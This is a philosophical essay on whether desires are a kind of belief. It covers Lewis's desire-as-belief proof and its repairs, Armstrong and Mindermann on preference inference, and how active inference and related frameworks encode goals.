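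Premise 1 is true of Jeffrey's agents if their utilities are bounded above or below. But even if we grant premise 2, the conclusion is too strong, because every pair that Bolker's theorem allows contains both a probability and a utility. Similarly, turning the axes on a map changes a town's coordinates, but we still need two of them to find it. At most, the argument shows that nothing settles exactly which beliefs and desires the agent has.

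Premise 2 is also doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices, though some defend equating preference with choice, at least in economics. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* (2025) adds that the probabilities and utilities derived from someone's choices need not be her actual beliefs and desires, but suggests that they are still the best explanation of her preferences. That is reasonable when only one pair of probabilities and utilities fits her choices, but here many pairs fit equally well, so any reason to prefer one must come from something other than her choices.

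The original and transformed agents will continue to make the same choices whatever they observe, provided they update by conditioning. Conditioning removes some worlds and rescales the rest, while the transformation multiplies each world's probability by a factor that depends only on that world's utility, so the order of the two operations makes no difference. Suppose a signal appears before 90% of wins and 30% of losses. When the original agent sees it, its probability of winning rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and Gamble is worth 1.5. For the transformed agent, the probability rises from 0.57 to 0.8, and Gamble is worth $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, compared with 0.5 for Safe. Both agents switch to Gamble.

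Calibration, the match between forecasts and frequencies, distinguishes the two agents. Gamble wins a quarter of the time. However many times the transformed agent watches others play, the probability it assigns to winning when it plays stays at 0.57, because the evidence never removes the factor of $1 + u$. We would have to look at the number the agent stores to discover this. Paying for accurate forecasts wouldn't reveal it, because making a report is a choice, and both agents would report 0.25. If "probability" means a number that ought to match the frequency of wins, the original agent has the right one.

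We can also separate them by asking which events the agent thinks more likely. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay comparing Savage and Jeffrey, mentions that treating such comparisons as basic facts about the agent, alongside its preferences, can make the probabilities unique. In the table above, gambling and losing is originally three times as likely as gambling and winning, but after the transformation gambling and winning is more likely.

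The agent's internal structure is another reason to prefer the original description. Suppose the designer raises the value of the prize from 3 to 5. Only the utility changes in a program that stores the original numbers, but a program that stores the transformed numbers has to raise both the utility of winning, from 0.75 to 0.83, and the "probability" of winning, from 0.57 to 0.67, although nobody has learned anything about the odds. Bolker's theorem doesn't rule out this comparison, because the theorem covers one preference ranking at a time and the designer has changed the ranking.

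The literal swap shows this more clearly. If the agent learns that Gamble pays half the time, the swapped "probabilities" stay at 0.25, 0.75 and 0, while the "returns" from gambling change from 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 2 and 2. Only the numbers labelled as returns change with evidence, so they still represent the agent's beliefs, and the numbers labelled as probabilities still represent its desires.

### When the agent may be irrational

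So far, the observer could assume that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The observer knows the environment and exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and has to work out the reward function.

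Any reward function can fit an agent's choices, given a suitable assumption about how the agent chooses. An agent that always picks Safe might prefer Safe and choose well, or prefer Gamble and reliably choose the option it likes least. It might also have no preferences and pick Safe by reflex. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation preserves the agent's ranking of options, but here the choices don't determine even that ranking.

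The usual remedy is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

- Given any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, a few extra lines of code reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly longer.
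- A few lines also suffice to build a trivial explanation from the behaviour itself, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.
- The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably much longer, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

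The last step is a conjecture, and much depends on it. When explanations are weighted by simplicity in the standard way, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the true planner and reward function were also the shortest, even a few extra lines could therefore make the rivals much less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in effect that they won't be the shortest, because people's judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and even with the order of the questions, and so contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

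They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. This seems right for an observer who can see only behaviour. An engineer who can inspect the program has more evidence. If it contains a table of odds that changes with experience and a separate table of payoffs that doesn't, it would be perverse to describe the agent as hating rewards and pursuing them by mistake, even though that description predicts every choice the agent makes.

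## Lewis's argument that desires are not beliefs about what is good

Someone who thinks that desires are beliefs can accept that an agent stores its odds and its payoffs separately, and say that the payoffs are a special kind of belief. They then have to say what these beliefs are about. Wanting something could be believing that it would be good or, on the forecast view, expecting it to happen. The rat that expects not to be hungry fits the forecast view, because it can expect this without having any opinion about whether being fed is good.

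David Lewis argued against the goodness view with a mathematical proof in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996). Control as inference, return-conditioned policies and active inference are closer to the forecast view, because they assign probabilities to what happens rather than to claims about value.

### The proof

Lewis worked in Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Let desirabilities run from 0 to 1, and write $\mathring{A}$ for the proposition that $A$ would be good. According to the *desire-as-belief thesis*, every rational agent satisfies

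$$U(A) = P(\mathring{A}) .$$

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, stress that $\mathring{A}$ has to be the same proposition for every agent, whatever the agent believes. The equation must therefore still hold after an agent updates on any evidence.

The proof doesn't depend on what "good" means. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that $\mathring{A}$ could be the proposition that $A$ will satisfy the agent's own considered desires, so the result is also a problem for people who think that value depends entirely on desire. They add that a Humean could accept the thesis, because Smith allowed that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. Refuting the thesis therefore rules out one rival to the Humean theory but doesn't prove the theory.

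Lewis's simpler proof goes like this:

1. Learning that $A$ is true does not change how desirable $A$ is. The average covers only possibilities in which $A$ is true, and conditioning on $A$ leaves their relative probabilities alone. This premise is called *invariance*.
2. The thesis holds both before and after the agent learns $A$, so $P(\mathring{A}) = U(A) = P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$. In other words, $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ must be probabilistically independent.
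3. Ordinary updating can destroy this independence. If the agent learns that at least one of $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ is true, the probability of $\mathring{A}$ rises, but its probability given $A$ stays the same.
4. An agent that satisfies the thesis can therefore violate it after one piece of evidence, without having done anything irrational.

Suppose Nora has applied for a job and considers 100 equally probable possibilities:

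| | The job would be good | The job would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She gets it | 30 | 20 |
| She doesn't get it | 30 | 20 |

She thinks it 60% likely that getting the job would be good, so by the thesis its desirability is 0.6. A well-informed friend now tells her, "Either you've got the job or it would be a good one for you." This rules out the 20 possibilities in the bottom right corner. The job would be good in 60 of the remaining 80, so the probability that it would be good rises to 0.75. But the friend has ruled out none of the possibilities in which she gets it, so its desirability is still 0.6.

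Hájek and Pettit note that requiring belief and desire to match only roughly doesn't help, because the gap between them can be large. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) gives the example of learning that $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ are not both true. If Nora learned this, her probability that the job would be good would be 0.43, but her probability that it would be good given that she gets it would be 0.

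### Changing the thesis

The smallest repair came from Huw Price in 1989. As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains, Price replaced the probability that $A$ would be good with the probability that it would be good *given* $A$:

$$U(A) = P(\mathring{A} \mid A) .$$

For Nora this is 0.6 both before and after her friend's remark. Price thus gives up the equation that forced independence in step 2. Lewis answered that one can rewrite Price's version as $U(A) = P(G \mid A)$, where $G$ is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same starting beliefs and the same evidence would then have to want the same things. Lewis thought this was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism, but did not try to refute it.

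Campbell replies that $G$ could differ between people. He also argues that the original thesis already implies that the probability of $\mathring{A}$ is always equal to a conditional probability, in which case independence can never fail. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can behave this way, except in trivial cases. Campbell calls that argument controversial. If it is sound, the thesis as Campbell reads it is still refuted, because no proposition could have the probabilities it requires of $\mathring{A}$.

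Price's equation has the same form as Cooper's method for turning utilities into the probability of a "yes", so Lewis's proof does not rule out that method. The proof also does not settle whose goal "yes" expresses, since a designer can define "yes" differently for each agent.

Hájek and Pettit let $\mathring{A}$ vary with the agent's beliefs and desires. After the friend's remark, "the job would be good" could express a different proposition, one that has a probability of 0.6. Some ethical theories already work like this. If "good" means "I approve of it", its meaning depends on the speaker. If the right action is the one that does the most good by the agent's own estimate, what counts as right changes with the agent's beliefs.

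Lewis thought this victory too easy, because for almost any agent some proposition will have the required probability, and nothing makes it the proposition that $A$ is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that an ethical theory can specify which proposition it is. They accept that if "good" reports the speaker's approval, Nora and a friend who disagree about the job are not, strictly speaking, contradicting each other. They suggest, though, that people who assume they have similar minds can still treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. This explains why arguing would be worthwhile, but it seems to give up the ordinary idea that one of them is saying something false.

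John Broome changed the thesis differently, by allowing degrees of goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson show why degrees are needed even if nobody learns anything. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and you are 95% sure that it would be good to save Ann. Saving both is about twice as desirable, so under the original thesis the probability that saving both would be good would have to be about 190%, which is impossible. Similarly, an agent certain that a reward of 1 and a reward of 3 would each be good would have to want them equally.

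In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome instead equates desirability with expected goodness:

$$U(A) = \sum_g g \, P(\text{the world is good to degree } g \mid A) .$$

If goodness equals reward, this ranks Safe above Gamble, as it should. "Expectation" here means a weighted average, and an agent can give an outcome a high expected goodness while thinking it very unlikely.

After this repair, the equation no longer divides Humeans from their opponents. Broome says that both should accept it, and that they disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation is Jeffrey's own formula for desirability with the possibilities sorted by how good they are. The repair may also have a problem, since *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* presents a proof that Broome's version is compatible with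 three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

### Questioning what happens when the agent learns

Stefánsson rejects the Invariance premise in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*. Jeffrey's desirabilities are usually taken to measure how welcome a piece of news would be, and nothing is news to someone already certain of it. Suppose Nora's life would have a value of 0.6 with the job and 0.2 without it. At even odds, she expects a value of 0.4, so hearing that she has the job is worth 0.2 to her. If she is 90% sure, she expects 0.56 and the news is worth only 0.04. Once she is certain, it is worth nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they do not already have.

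This shows that invariance fails for one measure of desire, but it doesn't save the original thesis. Nora presumably still believes that the job is good after she gets it, so if her desire for it falls to zero, it no longer matches her belief. To keep Broome's equation on this measure, Bradley and Stefánsson have to let propositions about degrees of goodness change their content as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do. They also think that the example of Ann and Bob refutes the original thesis whether or not invariance is true.

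Bradley and List keep invariance and block step 3 instead. They describe each possible world by a factual part and an evaluative part, and let the probability of any combination be the product of the probabilities of its parts. Learning a fact then never changes the probability of a value, so if $A$ is purely factual and $\mathring{A}$ purely evaluative, they stay independent whatever facts the agent learns. The friend's remark to Nora isn't a counterexample, because it mixes fact and value.

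This proves that the thesis can be consistent, but consistency comes with a serious drawback. News that the job involves night shifts would be purely factual, so it could not make the job any less desirable. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only situations whose facts are completely specified, including the night shifts, but most of what people want is not specified so fully.

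Bradley and List would give up invariance where facts and values are correlated. They imagine an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting, so she prefers worlds in which athletic ability depends more on jumping. If she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might prefer worlds in which sprinting counted for more.

One can also doubt that anyone could learn exactly what Nora's friend told her and nothing else. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, accepts for the sake of argument that learning is conditioning, but denies that an agent could coherently learn just any proposition. This reply seems promising, but its defenders need an independent account of which evidence is possible. Otherwise they are excluding whatever evidence would refute them.

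Williams is less hopeful about a reply from Byrne and Hájek. They argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that the thesis may survive in causal decision theory, where an agent judges an action by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. Learning $A$ can then change how desirable $A$ is. Williams rebuilds the proof for popular formulations of causal decision theory and argues that the one formulation that escapes the proof has other faults. Alternatively, Byrne and Hájek suggest that Lewis refuted the thesis only for extremely idealised agents. This reply may well be right about people, but it gives up the claim that the thesis describes perfect rationality.

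### Expecting something is not wanting it

Klein uses Lewis's result against predictive theories of the brain, but the proof concerns beliefs about goodness. It does not directly apply to an agent whose goal is a forecast. A much shorter argument does. If wanting something were expecting it, desirability would equal probability:

$$U(A) = P(A) .$$

The probability that one of two incompatible outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities, but its desirability is an average of their desirabilities. For an agent that gambles, "I win or I lose" has a probability of 1, so by the equation the agent should want this more than it wants to win. But in Jeffrey's theory, its desirability lies between those of winning and losing.

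Even if only some expectations are desires, as a defender could say, ordinary examples show that how strongly someone expects an outcome is a poor guide to how much they want it. A man whose brother has died may desperately wish that his brother were alive, while giving this a probability of 0. A student who left most of an exam blank is certain that she has failed, and dreads it. Someone at a bus stop is just as certain that the next bus will be a number 12, and doesn't care.

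The version of active inference with prior preferences can represent all three, because it keeps forecasts and preferences apart:

| Outcome | Forecast probability | Preferred probability |
|---|---|---|
| The brother is alive | 0 | 0.99 |
| The student has failed | 1 | 0.01 |
| The next bus is a 12 rather than a 14 | 1 | 0.5 |

The man's preference is still in the table, but it affects none of his choices because his brother is dead under every plan. The student's preference could affect her choices. If she could take a new exam with an even chance of passing, and only the new result counted, her expected log-preference would rise from −4.61 to −2.31.

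The bus example raises a small difficulty when forecasts are scored by risk, the divergence of the forecast from the preferred distribution. A certain number 12 has a risk of 0.69, while an even chance of either bus has a risk of zero. The agent would therefore prefer not to be certain which bus was coming, for the same reason that it prefers Gamble to Safe. An agent that used only expected log-preference would be indifferent, as the passenger is.

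None of this works if a single distribution has to represent both the student's beliefs and her preferences. If she gives failure a probability of 1, then failing is also what she most prefers. If she gives it 0.01, she has the right preference but expects to have passed, and sees no need for a new exam. A probability of 0.5 can't express both her certainty that she failed and her dread of failing.

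The same thing happens in the two-option example. Suppose an agent uses its overall forecast of its own rewards as its preferred distribution. If it expects to choose Safe and Gamble equally often, the risk is 0.69 for both options. If it expects to gamble nine times in ten, the risk is 0.11 for Gamble and 2.30 for Safe. Because the two options never give the same reward, the risk of each is $-\ln$ of the probability that the agent will choose it. Replacing the prize of 3 with a penalty of 300 would not change these risks, so the agent follows its habit whatever the reward.

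Optimistic predictions, such as a starving organism's prediction of healthy blood sugar, avoid this because they persist despite the evidence. But to ration her last food sensibly, a starving woman also needs an accurate forecast of how hungry she will be tomorrow. A defender can reply that her brain holds both predictions, perhaps one in the circuits that regulate her body and the other in the circuits she uses to plan. That is plausible, but she then has one probability for what will happen and another for what she is trying to bring about.

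## Whether encoded goals respond to evidence as beliefs do

A woman who learns that her train isn't running stops expecting it, but she may want to get to work as much as ever. This suggests testing any agent whose goal is a probability by showing it that it has not achieved the goal and checking whether the probability changes. The goal works like a belief if the probability moves towards what happened, and like a desire if the probability stays the same and the agent tries something else.

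One observation may not be enough to distinguish a goal from a belief, because strong beliefs also resist revision. Suppose the woman expects her train to run because it ran on 999 of 1,000 mornings. A single cancellation lowers her estimate of the probability that it will run from 0.999 to 0.998, but a thousand cancellations in a row lower it to about 0.5. How quickly a belief changes depends on the evidence behind it, whereas a goal need not change however much evidence accumulates.

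The test does not define desire, because a real desire can also fade in response to failure. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting it once they start to lose. With an artificial agent, though, we can read the rule that changes each number and see whether failure alone weakens the goal.

The rule that governs a number is more informative than the number's name. Junker and colleagues note that this literature calls any probability distribution over a set of states a "belief". By that standard, a preferred distribution is a belief whatever the agent does with it. They add that the direction of fit depends on the system around the distribution. In the mountain car, for example, switching learning off and action on turned a belief into a target.

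### One prediction in two roles

Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that predictive theories of the brain can explain desire using prediction alone. On his account, desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which cause actions, so the same construct serves as both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues explain that, in this proposal, a desire is a prediction of what the agent would sense if it had already acted, and the prediction's precision determines the desire's strength.

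A person may predict that she would smell coffee if she walked into the kitchen. If she goes and finds none, she will expect it less next time, so this prediction responds to evidence. But she can predict just as reliably that she would feel cold if she walked into the garden, and she stays indoors. Something other than the evidence must explain why she goes to the kitchen and not the garden. Finding no coffee may also make her want it more, even though she now expects it less.

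Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum. Giving a prediction more weight means giving less weight to the evidence that could correct it, so a prediction can't work as a desire and a belief at the same time. For example, one state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug.

The earlier example of the moving hand shows the trade-off. With precisions of 9 for the prediction and 1 for the senses, a gap of 9 cm drove the movement. If somebody knocks the hand 3 cm off course, the estimate shifts by only 0.3 cm. Raising the precision of the senses to 9 would increase that shift to 1.5 cm, but it would also shrink the gap driving the movement to 5 cm. Yet Yon and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust a reaching movement midway when something unexpectedly disturbs it.

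A defender could answer that the brain turns down only the signals from muscles and joints, while vision keeps tracking the hand. That seems plausible, and Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, though they hold that at least one does. If vision tracks where the hand is while another circuit predicts where it will be, the brain has two states about the hand, and only the visual one changes to fit the evidence.

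They also mention clinical cases in which an urge persists after the person's expectations have changed. People with an addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, turns the difficulty into a dilemma about learning. As Junker and colleagues present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

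1. A prediction can drive action only if the agent keeps it when it fails to come true. Otherwise the agent would remove the mismatch by changing its mind.
2. Agents sometimes have to give up such predictions. Someone who learns that the water is contaminated should drop the prediction "When I am thirsty, I drink water."
3. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot allow the second kind of revision and block the first. If evidence can overturn the prediction, then a long thirst with nothing to drink is also evidence against it, and the agent would stop looking for water just when it needed some.
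4. The agent therefore needs another rule for revising these predictions.

The agent could leave the water alone without revising anything if the belief included the exception: "Unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water." Junker and colleagues answer that the exceptions would never end. The water may be scalding, it may belong to someone else, or a child may need it more. No creature could carry a list of exceptions for every situation it might meet, and evolution probably could not have supplied one.

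A better reply gives the agent only a few stubborn predictions, such as that its body will stay hydrated and healthy, and lets it use ordinary beliefs to work out what to drink. Learning about the contamination then changes a belief about what the water does, but not the stubborn predictions. This reply handles the case of the contaminated water, and a Humean could describe that case the same way, since the thirsty person's desire for health never changed. Some defenders already divide predictions along these lines. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests that goals tied to survival are probably hardwired, while goals that depend on circumstances may change.

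However, this reply depends on dividing predictions into those that evidence can revise and those that it cannot, and the second group does everything that desires were supposed to do. The reply also doesn't account for people who come to want something new for its own sake, such as someone who takes up the cello at fifty. In that case, a prediction that evidence cannot revise would have to change, which raises Klein's question about the rule again.

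### A blue world and a preference for red

Yon and colleagues suggested that models might restore the distinction by making separate predictions about the state of the world and about the agent's actions. In 2020 they wrote that theorists had not taken this step. Junker and colleagues argue that one branch of active inference had already taken it when it began to score plans against prior preferences.

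They describe an agent whose surroundings may be red or blue, and whose preferred distribution, C, favours red. At first it doesn't know which places are which colour. It explores, sees only blue, and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world, but C doesn't change. If C gives red a probability of 0.9 and the agent starts as if it had seen each colour once, then after 50 blue observations it predicts blue with a probability of 51/52, or about 0.98, while C still gives red 0.9.

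The preference makes no difference as long as every plan leads to blue, because every plan then has the same expected log-preference, −2.30. But suppose the agent can enter a room it knows nothing about, where red and blue seem equally likely. Entering has an expected log-preference of −1.20, so the agent enters. The fifty earlier blue outcomes changed its predictions about where it would find red, but left its preference for red unchanged.

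Junker and colleagues conclude that C functions as a desire, because the agent evaluates its plans against C, and C is independent of the agent's beliefs about how its world works. The example is limited evidence, since C stays at 0.9 only because nobody wrote a rule for changing it, and they note that far less has been written about updating C than about updating the other tables. Still, an agent that used a single distribution for both predictions and preferences could not have behaved this way, because it would either have kept predicting red or stopped preferring it.

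A simulation by Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, shows the same separation at work. The agent moves around a frozen lake of three squares by three, looking for a Frisbee and avoiding a hole. One of two squares holds the Frisbee and the other is the hole. C makes the Frisbee $e^8$ times as probable as the hole, or about 3,000 times. After 20 episodes the researchers swapped the two. The agent went to the wrong square once, inferred that a swap had happened, and went to the right square from then on. Its belief about the Frisbee's location reversed after one failure, while its preference for the Frisbee stayed put. (The reinforcement learners in the comparison took about 40 episodes to recover, but the active inference agent had a head start, because its model already listed the two possible arrangements.)

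Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They distinguish active inference as a theory of movement, which need not include desires, from active inference as a theory of decisions, which does. In the decision models, they identify terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. They also simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and argue that the mathematics separates a drive to find things out from a drive for reward more finely than everyday language does. Junker and colleagues go further and think that an agent must be able to revise its desires separately from its beliefs, not only store them separately.

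Some proponents of active inference describe it differently. In their textbook *Active Inference* (2022), Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston write that scoring plans by expected free energy amounts to giving the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. They say that this replaces the notion of value with that of belief, and admit that it looks strange to anyone used to separating the two. *Hierarchical Active Inference* likewise holds that the theory doesn't need to represent how rewarding an outcome is separately, because prior beliefs already include it.

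The agent in the blue world is a problem for this description. It gives blue a probability of 0.98 wherever it has been. If it also believed that it would see red, it would hold two contradictory beliefs, and only one would respond to what it saw. Something close to the textbook's claim is true, however. The agent predicts its own actions from the scores of its plans, so it does expect to do whatever best suits its preferences. It can hold this belief about what it will try while expecting to fail.

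The textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* is not entirely consistent on this point either. A review with the same title (Lundh, 2026) quotes a passage in which a good fit between model and world has both a descriptive side, accounting for sensations, and a prescriptive side, bringing about preferred ones. Lundh welcomes this, arguing that prescriptions can't be reduced to descriptions, but finds it hard to accept that a bacterium has an "optimism bias" about its future. The book applies the theory to bacteria, which approach nutrients without any obvious ability to represent their chances of finding them.

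*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) is the most direct recent defence of the single-state view, and calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary. Krupnik collects several answers to Klein and to Yon and colleagues. One relies on "first priors", innate predictions that the body will be in the states typical of its species. Actions expected to lead to those states then become probable, and so "desirable". In another, the strength of a desire is a matter of precision. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) similarly starts from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others.

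These answers explain how a prediction could motivate action, but they do less to show that the prediction is a belief. The starving woman who rations her food has both a first prior of being fed and a forecast of her hunger, and only the forecast changes when she finds nothing to eat. Both can be called predictions, but they respond differently to the same evidence, which is the difference that the words "goal" and "belief" marked.

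### Preferences learned by counting

All of these goals stay fixed when the agent fails, but Sajid and colleagues also built agents whose goals change. They removed every preference from the agent on the frozen lake and let it learn C from the outcomes it observed, by the same kind of counting that it could use to learn about the lake. Each possible outcome starts with a count of 1, which goes up every time the agent observes that outcome. C is the counts divided by their total.

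Some of these agents came to seek the Frisbee and others the hole. An agent that fell into the hole early stayed there for the rest of the episode, repeatedly observed itself in a hole, and learned to prefer holes. Sajid and colleagues phrase the agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In further runs, the agent learned about the lake and its own preferences together. It explored at first, since every square offered something to learn, but after five trials it was going straight to the hole.

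A simplified version shows how much depends on early luck. Suppose there are only two outcomes, Frisbee and hole, and the agent knows where each one is. The score of each plan is then $-\ln C$ of the outcome it leads to, and the softmax turns this back into C, so the agent chooses the hole with the probability that C gives it. At first that probability is 1/2. If the agent falls in, the counts become 2 to 1 and it chooses the hole next time with probability 2/3. After a second fall the probability is 3/4. This process is known as Pólya's urn. The proportion of falls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that always took the more probable option would choose the hole every time after a single fall.

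This is the closest any of these frameworks comes to merging belief and desire. When the counts are 2 to 1, C gives the hole a probability of 2/3. That probability came from evidence and will change with further evidence. It is an accurate forecast, because the agent will choose the hole with probability 2/3. It is also the agent's goal, because the agent chooses the hole on account of it. Humeans who hold that no single state can be both a belief and a desire have to account for this case.

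Junker and colleagues argue that if the same evidence revises the preferences C and the agent's beliefs by the same rule, the two should converge, so that the agent can no longer like one thing and expect another. That holds for the agent's forecast of its own life. But its table of what each square contains doesn't converge on C, so an agent that prefers holes still knows where the Frisbee is.

Even so, this agent has a serious drawback. It comes to prefer whatever keeps happening to it, so it can't stay dissatisfied. Suppose it has found the Frisbee ten times, so that its counts are 11 to 1, and is then moved to a lake where both squares are holes. After ten falls it is indifferent between Frisbees and holes. After twenty, the counts are 11 to 21, and if someone moves it back to the first lake, it will choose the hole 66% of the time. The agent in the blue world would have gone straight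 back to looking for what it wanted.

Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random at first and keeps a tally. When it notices that it has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, it starts to order spaghetti more, and it ends up eating it happily for the rest of its life. They object that people don't learn what they like by counting. One bite can be enough, and an aversion to pain needs no learning. A tally also leaves out how different two dishes can taste to someone who has tried them equally often.

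Familiarity probably shapes some human tastes, so the mechanism may be partly realistic. But it seems hopeless as a complete account of how creatures come to value things, because an animal that was often hungry would learn to prefer hunger.

Sajid and colleagues accept that their agents may end up minimising reward, but deny that this makes them failures. On their view, an agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it, even if that means living in holes. They concede that anyone who wants the agent to solve a particular problem will not want it to develop "ulterior motives". The defence is coherent, but it sets a much lower standard for success. A real animal's survival depends on which habits it settles into as well as on having consistent ones.

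Some ways of learning C avoid this. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) mentions work in which an agent learns its preferences from simulations of an expert. If only the expert's outcomes enter the counts, C responds to evidence about what the expert achieves, but the agent's own falls don't change it. By the revision test, such an agent learns its goal as one learns a fact, then holds it as one holds a desire. Keeping C in a separate table therefore doesn't settle whether it works as a belief or a desire, because the hole-seeking agent has such a table too. The two agents differ in which observations can change it.

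### A hundred losses in a row

The two-option example allows the same test of every framework. Suppose each agent's goal is the payoff of 3, and someone makes it gamble 100 times in a game rigged to give 0 every time. If an agent keeps an estimate of the odds, the estimate starts at 0.25 with the weight of 100 earlier trials, so the losses halve it to 0.125. The learned preferences start with the same weight, and the optimistic prediction has a precision of 81, compared with 1 for each new result.

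| Framework | Goal before the losses | Goal after the losses | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control as inference | Success variable set to 1 | 1 | Falls to 0.125 |
| Return-conditioned policy | Target return of 3 | 3 | Not stored separately |
| Optimistic prediction, learning off | Predicted reward of 3 | 3 | Not stored separately |
| Optimistic prediction, learning on | Predicted reward of 3 | 1.34 | Not stored separately |
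| Fixed preferences | Preferred probability of 0.84 for a payoff of 3 | 0.84 | Falls to 0.125 |
| Learned preferences | Preferred probability of 0.84 for a payoff of 3 | 0.42 | Falls to 0.125 |

The results are clearest for control as inference and fixed preferences. In both, one number in the agent changes with the evidence and another does not, as one would expect from the Humean theory.

The return-conditioned policy's target stays the same because only the user can change it. Retraining on the new episodes wouldn't stop the policy from gambling either, because every episode that returned 3 still involves a gamble. Upside-down reinforcement learning sets its own targets during training, but only from its best episodes, so the targets can rise after successes but don't fall after failures.

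Optimistic predictions are the only case in which whether the encoded goal responds to evidence as a belief does depends on whether learning is on. With learning on, the prediction falls to 1.34 and will keep falling towards 0, as a belief should, but the agent loses its goal as this happens. With learning off, the agent keeps its goal but holds a false belief. This is a numerical example of Klein's dilemma. A very high precision only delays the loss of the goal.

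The agents in the last two rows start with the same preferences and receive the same evidence, but they end up making opposite choices. Before the losses, both score Gamble at 1.86 and Safe at 2.17 by expected free energy, with winning and losing as states. Lower is better, so both lean towards Gamble. After the losses, both assign the same lower probability to a win. The agent with fixed preferences therefore scores Gamble at 2.42 and leans towards Safe. For the agent with learned preferences, the preferred probability of a payoff of 0 has also risen from 0.04 to 0.52. It scores Gamble at 0.30 and Safe at 2.86, so it continues to gamble, now mainly because it expects to lose.

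## What turns an expectation into action

Someone who watched that last agent lose a hundred times, and who knew how it chose, could work out that it will gamble again with probability 0.93. The agent gives its own next gamble the same probability. The spectator does nothing about this forecast, but the agent gambles. A Humean can build an argument on the difference:

1. Two agents can hold the same forecast while only one of them acts to bring it about.
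2. So something other than the forecast moves the one that acts.
3. Whatever moves an agent to bring something about is a desire.
4. So an agent that acts on a forecast also has a desire.

The mountain car agent had the same expectation in training, when it could only watch, as in the test, when it used the engine. This answers the objection to premise 1 that the forecasts differ because the agent's is about itself and the spectator's is about somebody else. People also do nothing to fulfil some forecasts about themselves, such as a patient's expectation that her leg will kick when the doctor taps her knee.

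### The step that a spectator leaves out

Suppose a historian learns that an agent using control as inference succeeded, and wants to know whether it picked Safe or Steady. The historian should give Safe a probability of 0.56. The agent computes the same figure, but then it draws a random number and picks Safe 56% of the time. Each framework has some such step:

| Framework | Forecast that a spectator could share | What makes the agent act |
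|---|---|---|
| Control as inference | How likely each action is, given success | The program draws an action from these probabilities and carries it out |
| Return-conditioned policy | How likely each action is, given a return of 1 | A user enters 1, and the program draws an action and carries it out |
| Optimistic predictions | The hand will be at 10 cm | Reflexes contract the muscles until the senses agree |
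| Prior preferences | What each plan will lead to | The program favours plans with low expected free energy |

The extra step also determines whether the agent moves toward or away from what it predicts. If the reflexes made the muscles increase any mismatch instead of reducing it, predicting that the hand would be at 10 cm would drive it away from there. Premise 2 therefore seems right.

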